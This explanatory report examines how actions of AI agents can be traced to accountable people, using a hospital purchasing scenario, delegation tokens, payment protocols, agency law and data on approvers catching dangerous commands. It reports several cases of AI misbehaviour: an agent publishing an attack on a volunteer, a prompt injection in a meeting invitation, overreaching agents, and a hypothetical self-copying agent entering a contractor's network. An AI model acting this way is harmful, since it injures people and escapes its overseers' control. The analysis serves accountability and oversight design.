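So the experiment says little against limits, because an "ask" rule isn't one. The rules that did decide something blocked 31 overreaches and let 15 through, which is about two-thirds blocked. When the decision came back to the user, the figure was one-third. (People who write "never" may be more cautious to begin with, and their rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.)

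The high approval rate is more worrying. If the rule-writers had approved overreaches at the same rate as the first group, they would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did. Yan cannot explain the difference. Perhaps people who set up rules assume the system has already dealt with anything dangerous. That would count against mandates too, since any sensible mandate returns some decisions to a person.

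The four categories were also too coarse to separate necessary payments from unwanted ones. Even a spending cap would have failed, because the necessary ride cost $35 while the unwanted travel insurance and lounge pass cost $12 and $25. A rule that allowed payments only for transport to the airport would have worked. But coarse categories are only part of the explanation, because 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for access to private data, even though "never" would have blocked all the unwanted access and nothing necessary.

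The experiment has other limits. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended. The gap was 25.0 points among those assigned at random, but only 16 of them had written rules. Participants had no real money or messages at stake. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment compares whole designs rather than the effect of any one difference.

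The result counts mainly against asking people to write rules from scratch. Yan suggests showing users which actions would prompt them for approval, and turning repeated approvals into a narrow rule for them to confirm. A hospital could go further and give Ms Okafor a draft with a total already filled in, then run last month's orders through it and show her which ones the draft would have allowed.

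### What the author answers for

Ms Okafor should have to answer for everything the agent does within its mandate, including orders she never saw. If she answered only for the limits she set, nobody would answer for a bad order within them, since the agent can't and no one else approved it. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, observes that delegation in organizations redistributes responsibility without removing it. Her explanation will usually be about the limits. The finance director can ask why she allowed that kind of purchase, what she knew at the time, and whether she changed the mandate once she learned more.

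Sometimes she will have a good answer. If the agent buys from supplier B when supplier C was slightly cheaper, she can say that the saving was not worth checking every order. If recalled pumps get through because the recall list was a day out of date, she can point to the condition she wrote, and whoever maintains the list has more to explain. She has a poor answer for the original $180,000 because she set no total. If the hospital's software had no field for a total and she had complained about it, the digital systems manager should explain why the field was missing. He should also answer for any order that the gate let through against the mandate.

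Holding the person who signs an agent's mandate answerable only for its limits would also encourage vague mandates, since an agent can hardly break a limit that nobody wrote down. If she is answerable for everything the agent does, she has a good reason not to sign a mandate to "buy whatever the wards need", because she would have to answer for anything the agent decided to buy.

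## Records that trace an act to a person

If Ms Okafor answers for every order placed under her mandate, somebody has to be able to show which orders those were. Suppose the finance director opens the purchasing log and finds four payments by the user "okafor", the last at 3 am, when she was asleep. To question her fairly, the director needs to know which payments she made herself and which an agent made on her authority, but many systems do not record this.

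### A log with the wrong name in it

The easiest way to connect an agent to a supplier's website is to give it Ms Okafor's password, but the supplier then cannot tell the agent's orders from hers. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, services often log an agent's request the same way as the user's own. Ms Okafor could take the blame for an order she never saw, or blame the agent for one she typed herself, and the log would not show which of them had placed it. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to distinguish from a person because they click the same buttons.

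Giving the agent its own account only partly solves the problem, because the log shows that "purchasing-agent" placed the order but not for whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds this weakness in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, where every call traces to the agent's role but not to a human sponsor. The review also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' acts to a human sponsor in all their systems. It warns that such surveys may reflect commercial interests, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

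### Two names in one credential

Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let one program act for a person in another, such as an app that reads a user's calendar. A login server issues the app a token to show to the calendar service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes two kinds of token an agent might get. With impersonation, the token identifies only the user, Ms Okafor, and whoever receives it is in effect dealing with her. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies them both. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person, and the "act" (actor) field identifies whoever is acting for them.

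Suppose Ms Okafor changes her mandate to allow two levels of sub-agents. The purchasing agent hands the order to an ordering agent, which hands the payment to a payment agent.

1. Ms Okafor logs in, and the hospital's login server issues a token with her as "sub" and the purchasing agent as "act".
2. The purchasing agent calls the ordering agent with this token. The ordering agent sends it to the server along with proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token in which it is the current actor.
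3. The payment agent makes the same exchange and gets a token for the bank.

Leaving out details such as the expiry time, the bank receives this:

```
"sub": "okafor",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The current actor is outermost and the earliest is innermost. Starting with Ms Okafor and then reading the agents from the inside out gives the whole chain:

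Ms Okafor → purchasing agent → ordering agent → payment agent → bank

If the bank stores the token with the payment, the finance director can later see that the payment agent paid and that it was using Ms Okafor's authority.

The standard leaves some gaps. Proof of the agent's identity is optional in the exchange, and without it the new token is an impersonation token again. The bank must also ignore the earlier agents when it decides whether to allow the payment, because the standard treats them as "informational only". The "act" field doesn't have to show whether the actor is a person or software. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships or to classify actors by type.

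A more serious weakness is that the bank has to trust the login server to record the chain correctly. Another draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), proposes that each agent also sign a statement of its own step, covering the earlier steps it could see and the intended recipient. If the server later dropped the ordering agent from the chain, anyone holding the signed statements could detect the change.

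### Signatures, linked logs and credentials

Ms Okafor signs her mandate digitally with a private key that only she should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the mandate since. If someone changes her $100,000 limit to $1,000,000, the check fails.

An insider can still delete a signed document. A hash-linked log makes deletion detectable because each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone removes the second pump order, the fingerprint in the third entry no longer matches the entry before it. They could hide the deletion by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the hospital should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, whose copy would not match a rewritten log.

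The agent should not be able to edit the log, because an attacker who took over the agent could then erase the evidence. Linking can't reveal an order that nobody logged, which is a good reason for the gate to block any act it cannot record, as Muruaga's gateway does.

A verifiable credential is a signed claim that its holder can show to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles: an issuer signs the claim, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks it. The hospital could issue Ms Okafor a credential stating that she may buy medical equipment. A supplier could check the hospital's signature without phoning the hospital, but would still have to decide whether to trust it as an issuer. Some formats let the holder reveal only part of a credential, so Ms Okafor could prove her authority to buy pumps without disclosing her monthly budget.

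Ramil and colleagues list owners who deny responsibility for their agents among the threats their system should address. A signed delegation makes such a denial hard to believe, unless the owner can show that someone else had the signing key.

### Credentials made for agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, combine several of these ideas in a framework with three tokens:

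- **User's ID token.** This is an ordinary login token containing information about Ms Okafor.
- **Agent-ID token.** This identifies the particular agent and can describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationship to other systems.
- **Delegation token.** Ms Okafor signs this herself. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their fingerprints, and can state what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry time or a way to check whether she has revoked it.

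Ms Okafor logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who people are. She registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. Before granting access, a supplier checks that all three tokens are valid and belong together, so nobody can attach her delegation to a different agent. A token signed only by the hospital's server would prove that the server treated her as having delegated, so her own signature is better evidence that she did.

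Without an agent-ID token, a service may treat an agent as able to do whatever its user can. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. One patient's file includes a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It recommends a diagnosis anyway, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If a token had identified the limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video. So the token can also give the answerable person information they need before acting.

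Few people write permissions in a form that software can check. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate a plain instruction into precise rules for the user to correct and approve. They concede that users may miss translation errors and that attackers may trick the model into granting too much. The hospital should store both Ms Okafor's instruction and the rules she approved, so that if the agent had too much authority, the finance director could see whether she asked for it or missed a translation error.

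The framework could also help settle disputes with outsiders. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by acts that a reasonable outsider would think the principal had authorized. South and colleagues point out that a delegation token lets outsiders check the authority directly. A supplier that could have checked Ms Okafor's limits would have a weak excuse for accepting an order beyond them.

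### Seven requirements

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, proposes seven requirements for systems like these.

| Requirement | What it demands | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every act traces to a verified chain of people and agents, not just a valid login | Each organization checks only its own part of the chain |
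| Explicit delegation | The grant states the permitted acts, resources, recipients, time, depth and purpose | A shared vocabulary for the purpose of a task |
| Attenuation | Nobody passes on more authority than they received | A way for another organization to verify this |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources it can access | Any mechanism that enforces such a limit |
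| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and people can revoke it midway | Expiry that follows the task instead of the clock |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can block each act | A standard way to cover every act in every system |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Records lead to people and are good enough to reconstruct an incident | A way to match up the logs of different organizations |

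The review found no deployment in the literature that met all seven requirements across chains of several organizations. It also rated three designs. Two were for single organizations and met several requirements at least partly, but neither had any mechanism for attenuation or aggregation bounds. The third was an illustrative workflow between two organizations with separate logins and logs, and it met none of the seven even partly. The review attributes much of the problem to the fact that the credential passed from one component to the next does not include the task. The bank can see that the payment agent is authorized to pay, but not that the money is meant for pumps.

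These ratings are based on published descriptions, not inspections of working systems, so a company may have built something better without publishing it. The review doesn't claim its list is complete or minimal. It advises organizations with a single agent and no sub-agents to start with attribution, enforcement and audit, which seems sensible for a hospital just beginning to use agents.

### What a record can prove

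Suppose the hospital had kept perfect records of the original pump purchase. They would prove that someone with Ms Okafor's key authorized the agent to buy pumps for up to $50,000 per order. They would also show when this happened and that the agent placed four orders under that authority. This would be enough to identify Ms Okafor as the person to question and to rule out the claim that the agent exceeded its written limits.

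The records would not prove that the signer understood what she was signing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that a key's holder signed something from proof that the person understood and intended a particular result. Existing methods can provide the first, but the second is an open problem because a language model interprets the instruction before anything happens. The review argues that more cryptography cannot solve this, and suggests involving a person again before consequential acts.

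The hospital could at least store the screen Ms Okafor saw when she signed. She would have a poor excuse if it showed a plain warning that the agent had no total limit, and a much better one if it showed only code. She might have signed without reading in either case, but the director could judge whether the hospital had given her a fair chance to understand.

The records also would not prove that the agent followed the purpose of the grant, since an order can respect every limit and still be for faulty pumps. To check this, the finance director needs to know what the agent had read. In an example from the review, a user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The gate blocks the email, and the log shows that the request came from the invitation, not the user. A similar log at the hospital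 would show whether the agent had read the recall notice before it ordered the pumps, but not why it ordered them anyway.

### An agent without a known owner

All of this depends on someone requiring a credential that leads to a person. Nobody required one from the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer. As Willison reported, the agent answered Shambaugh's rejection with a link to its article about him, but neither the article nor the account name led to its owner.

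The owner came forward anonymously. Shambaugh described their explanation in a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. The owner said they had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the article appeared.

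That was probably the most important question to ask. The owner had given a partial account, but nobody could press them for the rest or impose consequences, so this was not accountability by Bovens's definition.

By contrast, Shambaugh knew whom to ask about a mistake in the press coverage. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations that he had never written. He guessed on The Shamblog that the writers had used a chatbot that could not open his website and made up the quotes. He asked Ars Technica for a correction and an explanation, and it issued a brief statement admitting that AI had fabricated the quotes.

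South and colleagues suggest that websites could admit only agents linked to verified people. If GitHub, the site where matplotlib's volunteers review code, had required this, Shambaugh would have had somewhere to send his complaint. An email address would be weak evidence of identity, since people can open accounts under false names. A determined owner might also pass the agent off as a human contributor. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises the question of whether even actuaries, who have to pass a long series of professional exams, could reliably identify whoever was behind an agent that sat the exams for them.

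### Privacy, unread logs and blame

A record detailed enough to trace every order also reveals much about how Ms Okafor works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* acknowledges that the traceability auditors need could also let others build sensitive profiles of people across many services. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could track which services each person's agents use. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, so that services cannot easily combine their data on that user.

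Pseudonyms protect Ms Okafor from suppliers but not from her employer, which knows who she is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests measures that would help more: encrypting sensitive fields, allowing access only for stated purposes and limiting how long records are kept. The hospital might let an investigator open her record after a complaint but bar her manager from browsing it to see how fast she works. Since managers could be tempted to break that rule, someone outside her chain of command should control access.

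A person can be identifiable to some parties without being identifiable to everyone, which matters to people who worry that traceable agents would end anonymity online. Jones and colleagues allow tokens to contain only a pseudonym. Prasad and colleagues let the next service see the whole delegation chain, part of it or only the current agent, while the login server keeps a fuller record. For example, a bank could see that an authorized hospital employee was behind a payment, and the hospital could find out which employee if something went wrong.

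Tracing an act to a person is harder when that person is a volunteer with no employer to keep their name on record. An identity provider would have to keep that record, which brings back the risk of surveillance. Websites could limit that risk by requiring verified owners only for agents, so people who write their own contributions could stay anonymous.

Often nobody reads the logs, so the four pump orders could sit in a perfect log for weeks. According to the review, checking records afterwards cannot prevent an irreversible act. Software can detect unusual behaviour, such as a fourth large order in a day, and alert someone. But records are mainly useful once somebody complains, because without them a patient or employee has little chance of contesting what an agent did. The review recommends checking that the system itself can produce the trace, so that staff don't have to piece it together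 by hand. The hospital could test this every month by timing how long it takes to trace a random payment to the answerable person.

People in Ms Okafor's position may worry most that their superiors will use the record against them. The bank's token lists her and three agents, but not the digital systems manager who gave the agents their tools or the chief operating officer who approved the project. An executive could print it out and say that the responsibility is plainly hers.

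The remedy is to record more of the decisions made above Ms Okafor. The review treats the organization that configures an agent as part of the chain of authority. It recommends that organizations register each agent's owner, permitted tools and policies, and require new approval when someone adds a tool. The hospital should log changes to an agent's settings as carefully as it logs purchases, including who made each change. If Ms Okafor asked for a limit on total spending and the digital systems manager refused, the record should include her request and his reply.

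## When agents of different organizations deal with each other

The hospital can log every decision its own staff make about the purchasing agent, but a supplier's sales agent sold the pumps and a bank handled the payment. Each of the three organizations keeps its own log, and no administrator can read all the logs or shut down all the agents. The supplier also has to decide whether the hospital's agent, which it does not control, is authorized to buy the pumps.

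*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure. In 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in a crowd-sourced mapping service and agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The assistants all report that they kept to the user's settings, some of the other agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorized the connection. Even if each company had a perfect log of its own part, the user would still not know whom to ask.

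A supplier could avoid the problem by refusing all agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether a website should be allowed to refuse an agent that a user has authorized. They argue that if it is, users and developers will invest too little in agents, because a website could shut them out at any time. But if websites can't refuse authorized agents, developers will invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the website and on other people. They prefer a rule that websites must admit agents that meet a standard, which would include proof of the user's permission, a way to withdraw it, and records that others can audit. Their simulations only illustrate the argument, but a supplier dealing with a stranger's agent would want much the same assurances.

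### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with employees who exceed their authority. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under it, a delegate has actual authority for an act if the delegate reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. A delegate has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal has authorized the act. The principal has to honour a contract that the delegate makes with either kind of authority.

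Suppose Ms Okafor's newer mandate is in force, with its limit of $100,000 in any 30 days, but the gate fails and the agent places a third order for $45,000. This order brings the total to $135,000, so the agent has no actual authority to place it. But the supplier cannot see the limit, and the hospital has opened an account for the agent and paid for the first two orders without complaint. The supplier could therefore reasonably believe that the third order was authorized. The hospital would probably have to pay, and could then ask the digital systems manager why the gate failed.

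The answer changes if the hospital told the supplier about the limit, or if the order was strange enough that the supplier should have asked about it, such as 400 pumps for a hospital with 30 beds. An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. If a stranger's agent claims to buy for the hospital, the hospital owes nothing unless the hospital itself did something to make the claim believable, such as signing a delegation token.

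This seems a fair way to divide the loss, since the hospital could have disclosed its limit and the supplier had no way to discover it. But the hospital may have had a good reason not to disclose it, because a supplier that knows how much an agent can spend may raise its prices.

Judges developed these rules for people, and the rules fit software imperfectly. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a court might treat the order as the hospital's own. It is also hard to say what the supplier reasonably believed if its sales agent took the order and no employee saw it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at a price far from the correct one, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. A court could similarly ask what the supplier's staff knew and what checks they built into the sales agent, because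 otherwise a supplier could protect itself by leaving out the checks.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Nobody has to argue about beliefs if the supplier can check the agent's authority before it ships anything. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol for this purpose in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, according to Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* adds that Google released version 0.2 at the same time, with support for purchases made while the user is away. (Older articles that mention "Intent" and "Cart" mandates describe the first version.)

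The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the user's permission into two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which is the company that supplies the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The seller's payment processor checks it too. If Ms Okafor wanted ten pumps and did not want to wait at her desk, the purchase would go like this:

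1. The agent drafts "open" versions of both mandates, which contain limits but no particular purchase. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable pumps, the quantity and the suppliers. The Payment Mandate sets the highest amount and who may receive it.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows Ms Okafor these limits. She confirms with something like a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
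3. The agent finds ten pumps. The supplier signs a checkout, a document with the items, the price and the terms.
4. The agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates for that checkout.
5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with Ms Okafor's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The supplier compares the closed Checkout Mandate with her limits and with its own latest checkout, then starts the payment.
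7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the supplier each return a signed receipt.

If Ms Okafor is present, she sees the supplier's finished checkout and signs the closed mandates herself.

Both closed mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the supplier's checkout, so the supplier can't raise the price after the agent signs, and a thief can't use a stolen Payment Mandate to buy something else. Each closed mandate also contains a fingerprint of the open mandate behind it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that these checks are needed because the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading a language model.

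The protocol also lets the hospital keep its budget private. Limits on money go to the payment side, so the supplier can rely on the credential provider's approval without learning how much more the agent could have spent. (This fails if the supplier processes its own payments.)

A mandate for ten pumps could have prevented the original mistake. The checkout has to contain exactly the quantity Ms Okafor listed, and one list of items can't cover several checkouts, so the agent would have needed four mandates for its four orders. But the software around an agent is mainly what has to prevent it from using one mandate for two purchases at once. Payment companies may reject the second purchase, though the protocol doesn't require them to.

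No standard rule covers recalls, though anyone can define a new one. A supplier that does not recognize a rule must treat the order as failing it, and can send the purchase back to Ms Okafor for direct approval. This is a sensible default, because a supplier's failure to recognize a safety rule then delays its sale instead of leaving the hospital with a faulty pump.

In a dispute, an adjudicator such as a card network would collect both mandates and both receipts. It would recalculate the checkout's fingerprint and confirm that it matches the one in each mandate, and that the receipts match the mandates. This would establish what the supplier offered, what limits the user approved and which purchase the payment was for. The supplier or the agent can provide the documents about the goods, and the agent, the credential provider, the network or the processor can provide those about the money.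 AP2 does not specify how to decide the dispute or how long anyone must keep the documents, so the hospital should store its own copies.

In one variant, the company that provides the agent obtains Ms Okafor's consent and then signs with its own key instead of hers. That signature is weak evidence of her consent if the company is a party to the dispute.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for purchases by agents, the seller and the shopping platform must also both support the mandates for them to apply, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. For card payments, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body behind many card standards, has published a draft framework for card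 payments by agents and asked for comments.

### Whether the buyer may spend the organization's money

The examples in Google's protocol involve people buying shoes and concert tickets for themselves. A supplier selling to a hospital needs to know not only that Ms Okafor approved a purchase, but also that she was authorized to spend the hospital's money. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, the Authority Protocol. All five authors are executives at ChainIT, the company that developed the protocol.

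The hospital keeps a record of who may act for it, for what purpose and up to what amount. Ms Okafor's entry allows her to spend up to $250,000 a month on medical equipment, and she grants the purchasing agent part of that authority. If she changes or withdraws the grant, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one, so an investigator can find out what the agent was allowed to do on any past day.

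When the agent proposes a payment of $45,000, the system checks the hospital's record, the grant and any rules the hospital has set. It then fingerprints the payment, reserves $45,000 of the remaining limit and issues a credential that works once and only for this payment. Just before the money moves, ten conditions must all hold, including that the authority is still valid and that the payment still matches its fingerprint. If the payment falls outside the grant, for example because it goes to a new payee, a person with independent authority over it must approve that exact payment.

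The hospital's own gate could do most of this. The Authority Protocol adds evidence that the bank or the supplier can check without seeing inside the hospital's systems. That evidence is only as accurate as the hospital's record. If Ms Okafor changed jobs in March and nobody updated the record until May, the system would confirm authority she no longer had for two months. For the protocol to work, the bank also has to refuse payments that arrive without the credential.

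The Authority Protocol does not guarantee a named person either. The grant can come from a "human or organizational principal", and the agent's registration lists a "responsible party or role". A hospital could fill in both fields with the words "purchasing department". The protocol should require a person's name in each.

### Revocation that reaches another firm late

Suppose the hospital's agent has passed an order to a broker, a firm that buys equipment for several hospitals. Ms Okafor learns of the recall at 10:00 and withdraws her grant. Her gate stops the purchasing agent at once, but the broker's agent still holds a valid credential, and at 10:20 it orders ten more pumps from the supplier, which has not heard that the grant was withdrawn.

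Under agency law the hospital may have to pay, because apparent authority lasts as long as the outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized, and this can be after the actual authority has ended. A firm that dismisses its buyer therefore has good reason to tell its suppliers the same day. It has much less time to warn them when the buyer is an AI agent that places orders within seconds.

AP2 limits the damage mainly through expiry. Its designers recommend the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in their examples last an hour. The Authority Protocol goes further by requiring a check that the authority is still current. How recent the check must be depends on the risk. A signed copy of an earlier check may be enough for a routine payment, while a risky one can require a live check. If the system cannot establish whether the authority is current, Blackburn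 and colleagues intend it to report that and not let the payment through by default.

The hospital and the supplier could settle in their contract who bears the remaining loss. Suppose the contract requires every order to have a check no more than five minutes old. If an order arrives at 10:03 with a check from 9:59, the supplier has met the terms, so the hospital pays even though Ms Okafor had already withdrawn the grant. If the order arrives at 10:20 with the same check, the supplier bears the loss. Several orders may still go through within five minutes. Requiring a live check every time would shorten the gap, but the supplier could sell nothing to the hospital whenever the hospital's server was down.

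A rule like this also helps decide whom to question. Ms Okafor can explain when she learned of the recall and how quickly she acted. If the hospital's server took half an hour to publish the withdrawal, the digital systems manager should explain the delay. If the supplier skipped the check, someone there should explain why.

### Liability firebreaks

Each firm that joins a chain of delegation makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistake further along. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents will carry out any request that isn't plainly forbidden. Each agent could then act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor", passing a small misunderstanding on to the next.

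One of their remedies is a liability firebreak, a point in the chain where an agent must either take on liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They think irreversible acts, such as financial trades, need stricter firebreaks than email drafts do.

At a firebreak, the broker's agent could accept liability for the pumps or ask Ms Okafor whether she wants to buy from this supplier. If the agent accepted liability and the supplier sent recalled pumps, the broker would compensate the hospital and try to recover the money from the supplier.

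When the broker's agent "accepts" liability, the broker is making the promise through it. A human buyer who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the seller with her own money, but an agent has none. Because the promise is consequential, the agent needs authority to make it, the hospital needs a way to check that authority, and someone at the broker should answer for letting software make promises of that size.

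The broker could write a mandate that lets its agent accept up to $50,000 of liability per order. That would cover the price of ten pumps but not a claim for an injured patient, so the agent would have to stop and ask unless the broker had insurance for liability above the limit. Most brokers would probably prefer their agents to ask anyway, since asking is little trouble for the broker. Ms Okafor could then face a stream of requests from other firms' agents, each asking her to take back the risk.

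A firebreak also determines only who pays. A broker could compensate the hospital promptly and never explain why its agent chose that supplier, so the contract should name a person at the broker who will explain the choice.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose giving agents something to lose through a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, which the human owner gives to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Anything an agent did without the certificate would not legally count as an act of the A-corp.

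That rule would largely eliminate apparent authority for these companies. A supplier that shipped pumps without checking the certificate would have no contract to enforce, however convincing the order looked. This is harsh but reasonable, because software can check a certificate in a moment. The rule works less well for harm outside contracts. An agent can break into a network without showing anyone a certificate, and the victim would still have to find out who was behind it.

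Every certified act would be traceable to a human owner, who could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agents directly. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so they expect it to avoid lawsuits and to keep control away from agents that might waste the company's assets. A-corps that manage this badly would run out of money. Nguyen and colleagues' objection to sanctioning software has less force here, because an agent only has to plan around a fine, not suffer from it. It is uncertain whether agents would plan this way reliably, particularly if they have picked up unintended goals.

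Even if the incentives work, a victim can sue a company but may not have a person to question. An owner may know as little about the company's agents as most shareholders know about the firms they invest in. Owners could also put very little money into a company that does dangerous work. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough, so legislators would have to make these companies compulsory for some uses. Legislators could also require minimum funds and a named director who understands the agents and can suspend the certificate.

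### The dispute over the recalled pumps

Suppose the hospital demands its original $180,000 back, and the parties have only ordinary logs. The hospital can produce Ms Okafor's instruction, which the supplier never saw. The supplier can produce four orders from the hospital's account, and the bank can produce records of four valid payments.

The hospital has a weak argument about the amount, because every order stayed within the only limit Ms Okafor set. It has a better argument about the recall, since a supplier that knew of the recall could hardly have believed that a hospital wanted those pumps. Its best claim is probably that the supplier sold faulty goods, which doesn't depend on the agent's authority. But the supplier may reply that its sales agent offered a different batch, and neither side can check the other's log.

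| Question | Ordinary logs | Agent Payments Protocol | Authority Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the agent? | The hospital's account placed the orders | Ms Okafor, or the agent's provider vouching for her | Ms Okafor, with the hospital's record of her own authority |
| What did the supplier offer? | Each side has its own version | A checkout with the supplier's signature | The details of the payment, but not necessarily of the pumps |
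| Were the orders within the limits? | Only the hospital has the instruction | The signed mandates contain the limits | The grant contains the limits, and the system reserved money for each order |
| Did anyone check for a recall? | The logs may not show it | Only if someone added a rule | Only if the hospital added a rule |

The supplier's signed checkout would help the hospital most. If it lists the batch number, and the recall notice predates the signature, the supplier can't deny that it offered recalled pumps. Google's protocol leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards, so the hospital should insist that the checkout include batch numbers.

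Better records would weaken the hospital's case about the money. If Ms Okafor had signed a mandate that allowed repeated orders with no limit on the total, her signature would show that the supplier had good reason to accept all four orders. The Authority Protocol might also have allowed them, because $180,000 is less than the $250,000 a month she may spend. It would have stopped them only if somebody had given the agent its own lower limit on total spending.

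These records don't have to name anyone at the supplier. The checkout carries the company's signature, and the sales agent may have offered the pumps without any employee knowing. An investigator could find Ms Okafor's name in minutes and then spend weeks writing to the supplier's customer service department. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the supplier, in the supply contract, to name a person who will explain what its sales agent offered and why recalled pumps were still in its catalogue.

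## Whether people who approve actually check

The hospital's records can prove that Ms Okafor approved a payment, but not that she read the request first. If she clicks "approve" without reading it, the hospital can attach her name to the purchase but is no better protected than if the agent had paid without asking. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to measure how often approvers notice a bad request.

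### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a language model acting as a classifier reviews the agent's commands in place of the user and decides whether to allow or block them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports making auto mode the default with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

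Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person checking behind the classifier would have added very little, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. (In practice, people might look harder at the few requests that a classifier passes to them, or they might assume that it has already caught anything dangerous.)

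Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, part of the decline could come from testers who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

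Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, so the design deserves a close look. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving, so they may have checked less than developers do at work. Anthropic also does not report how often they refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

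In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary acts by agents working for Anthropic's employees, so its good results don't seem to come from blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

So 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch on their own projects. People did much better in Yan's simulation, where they approved only about 40% of overreaching actions. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, far fewer than the classifier.

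### What users do on real projects

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of prompts were harmless.

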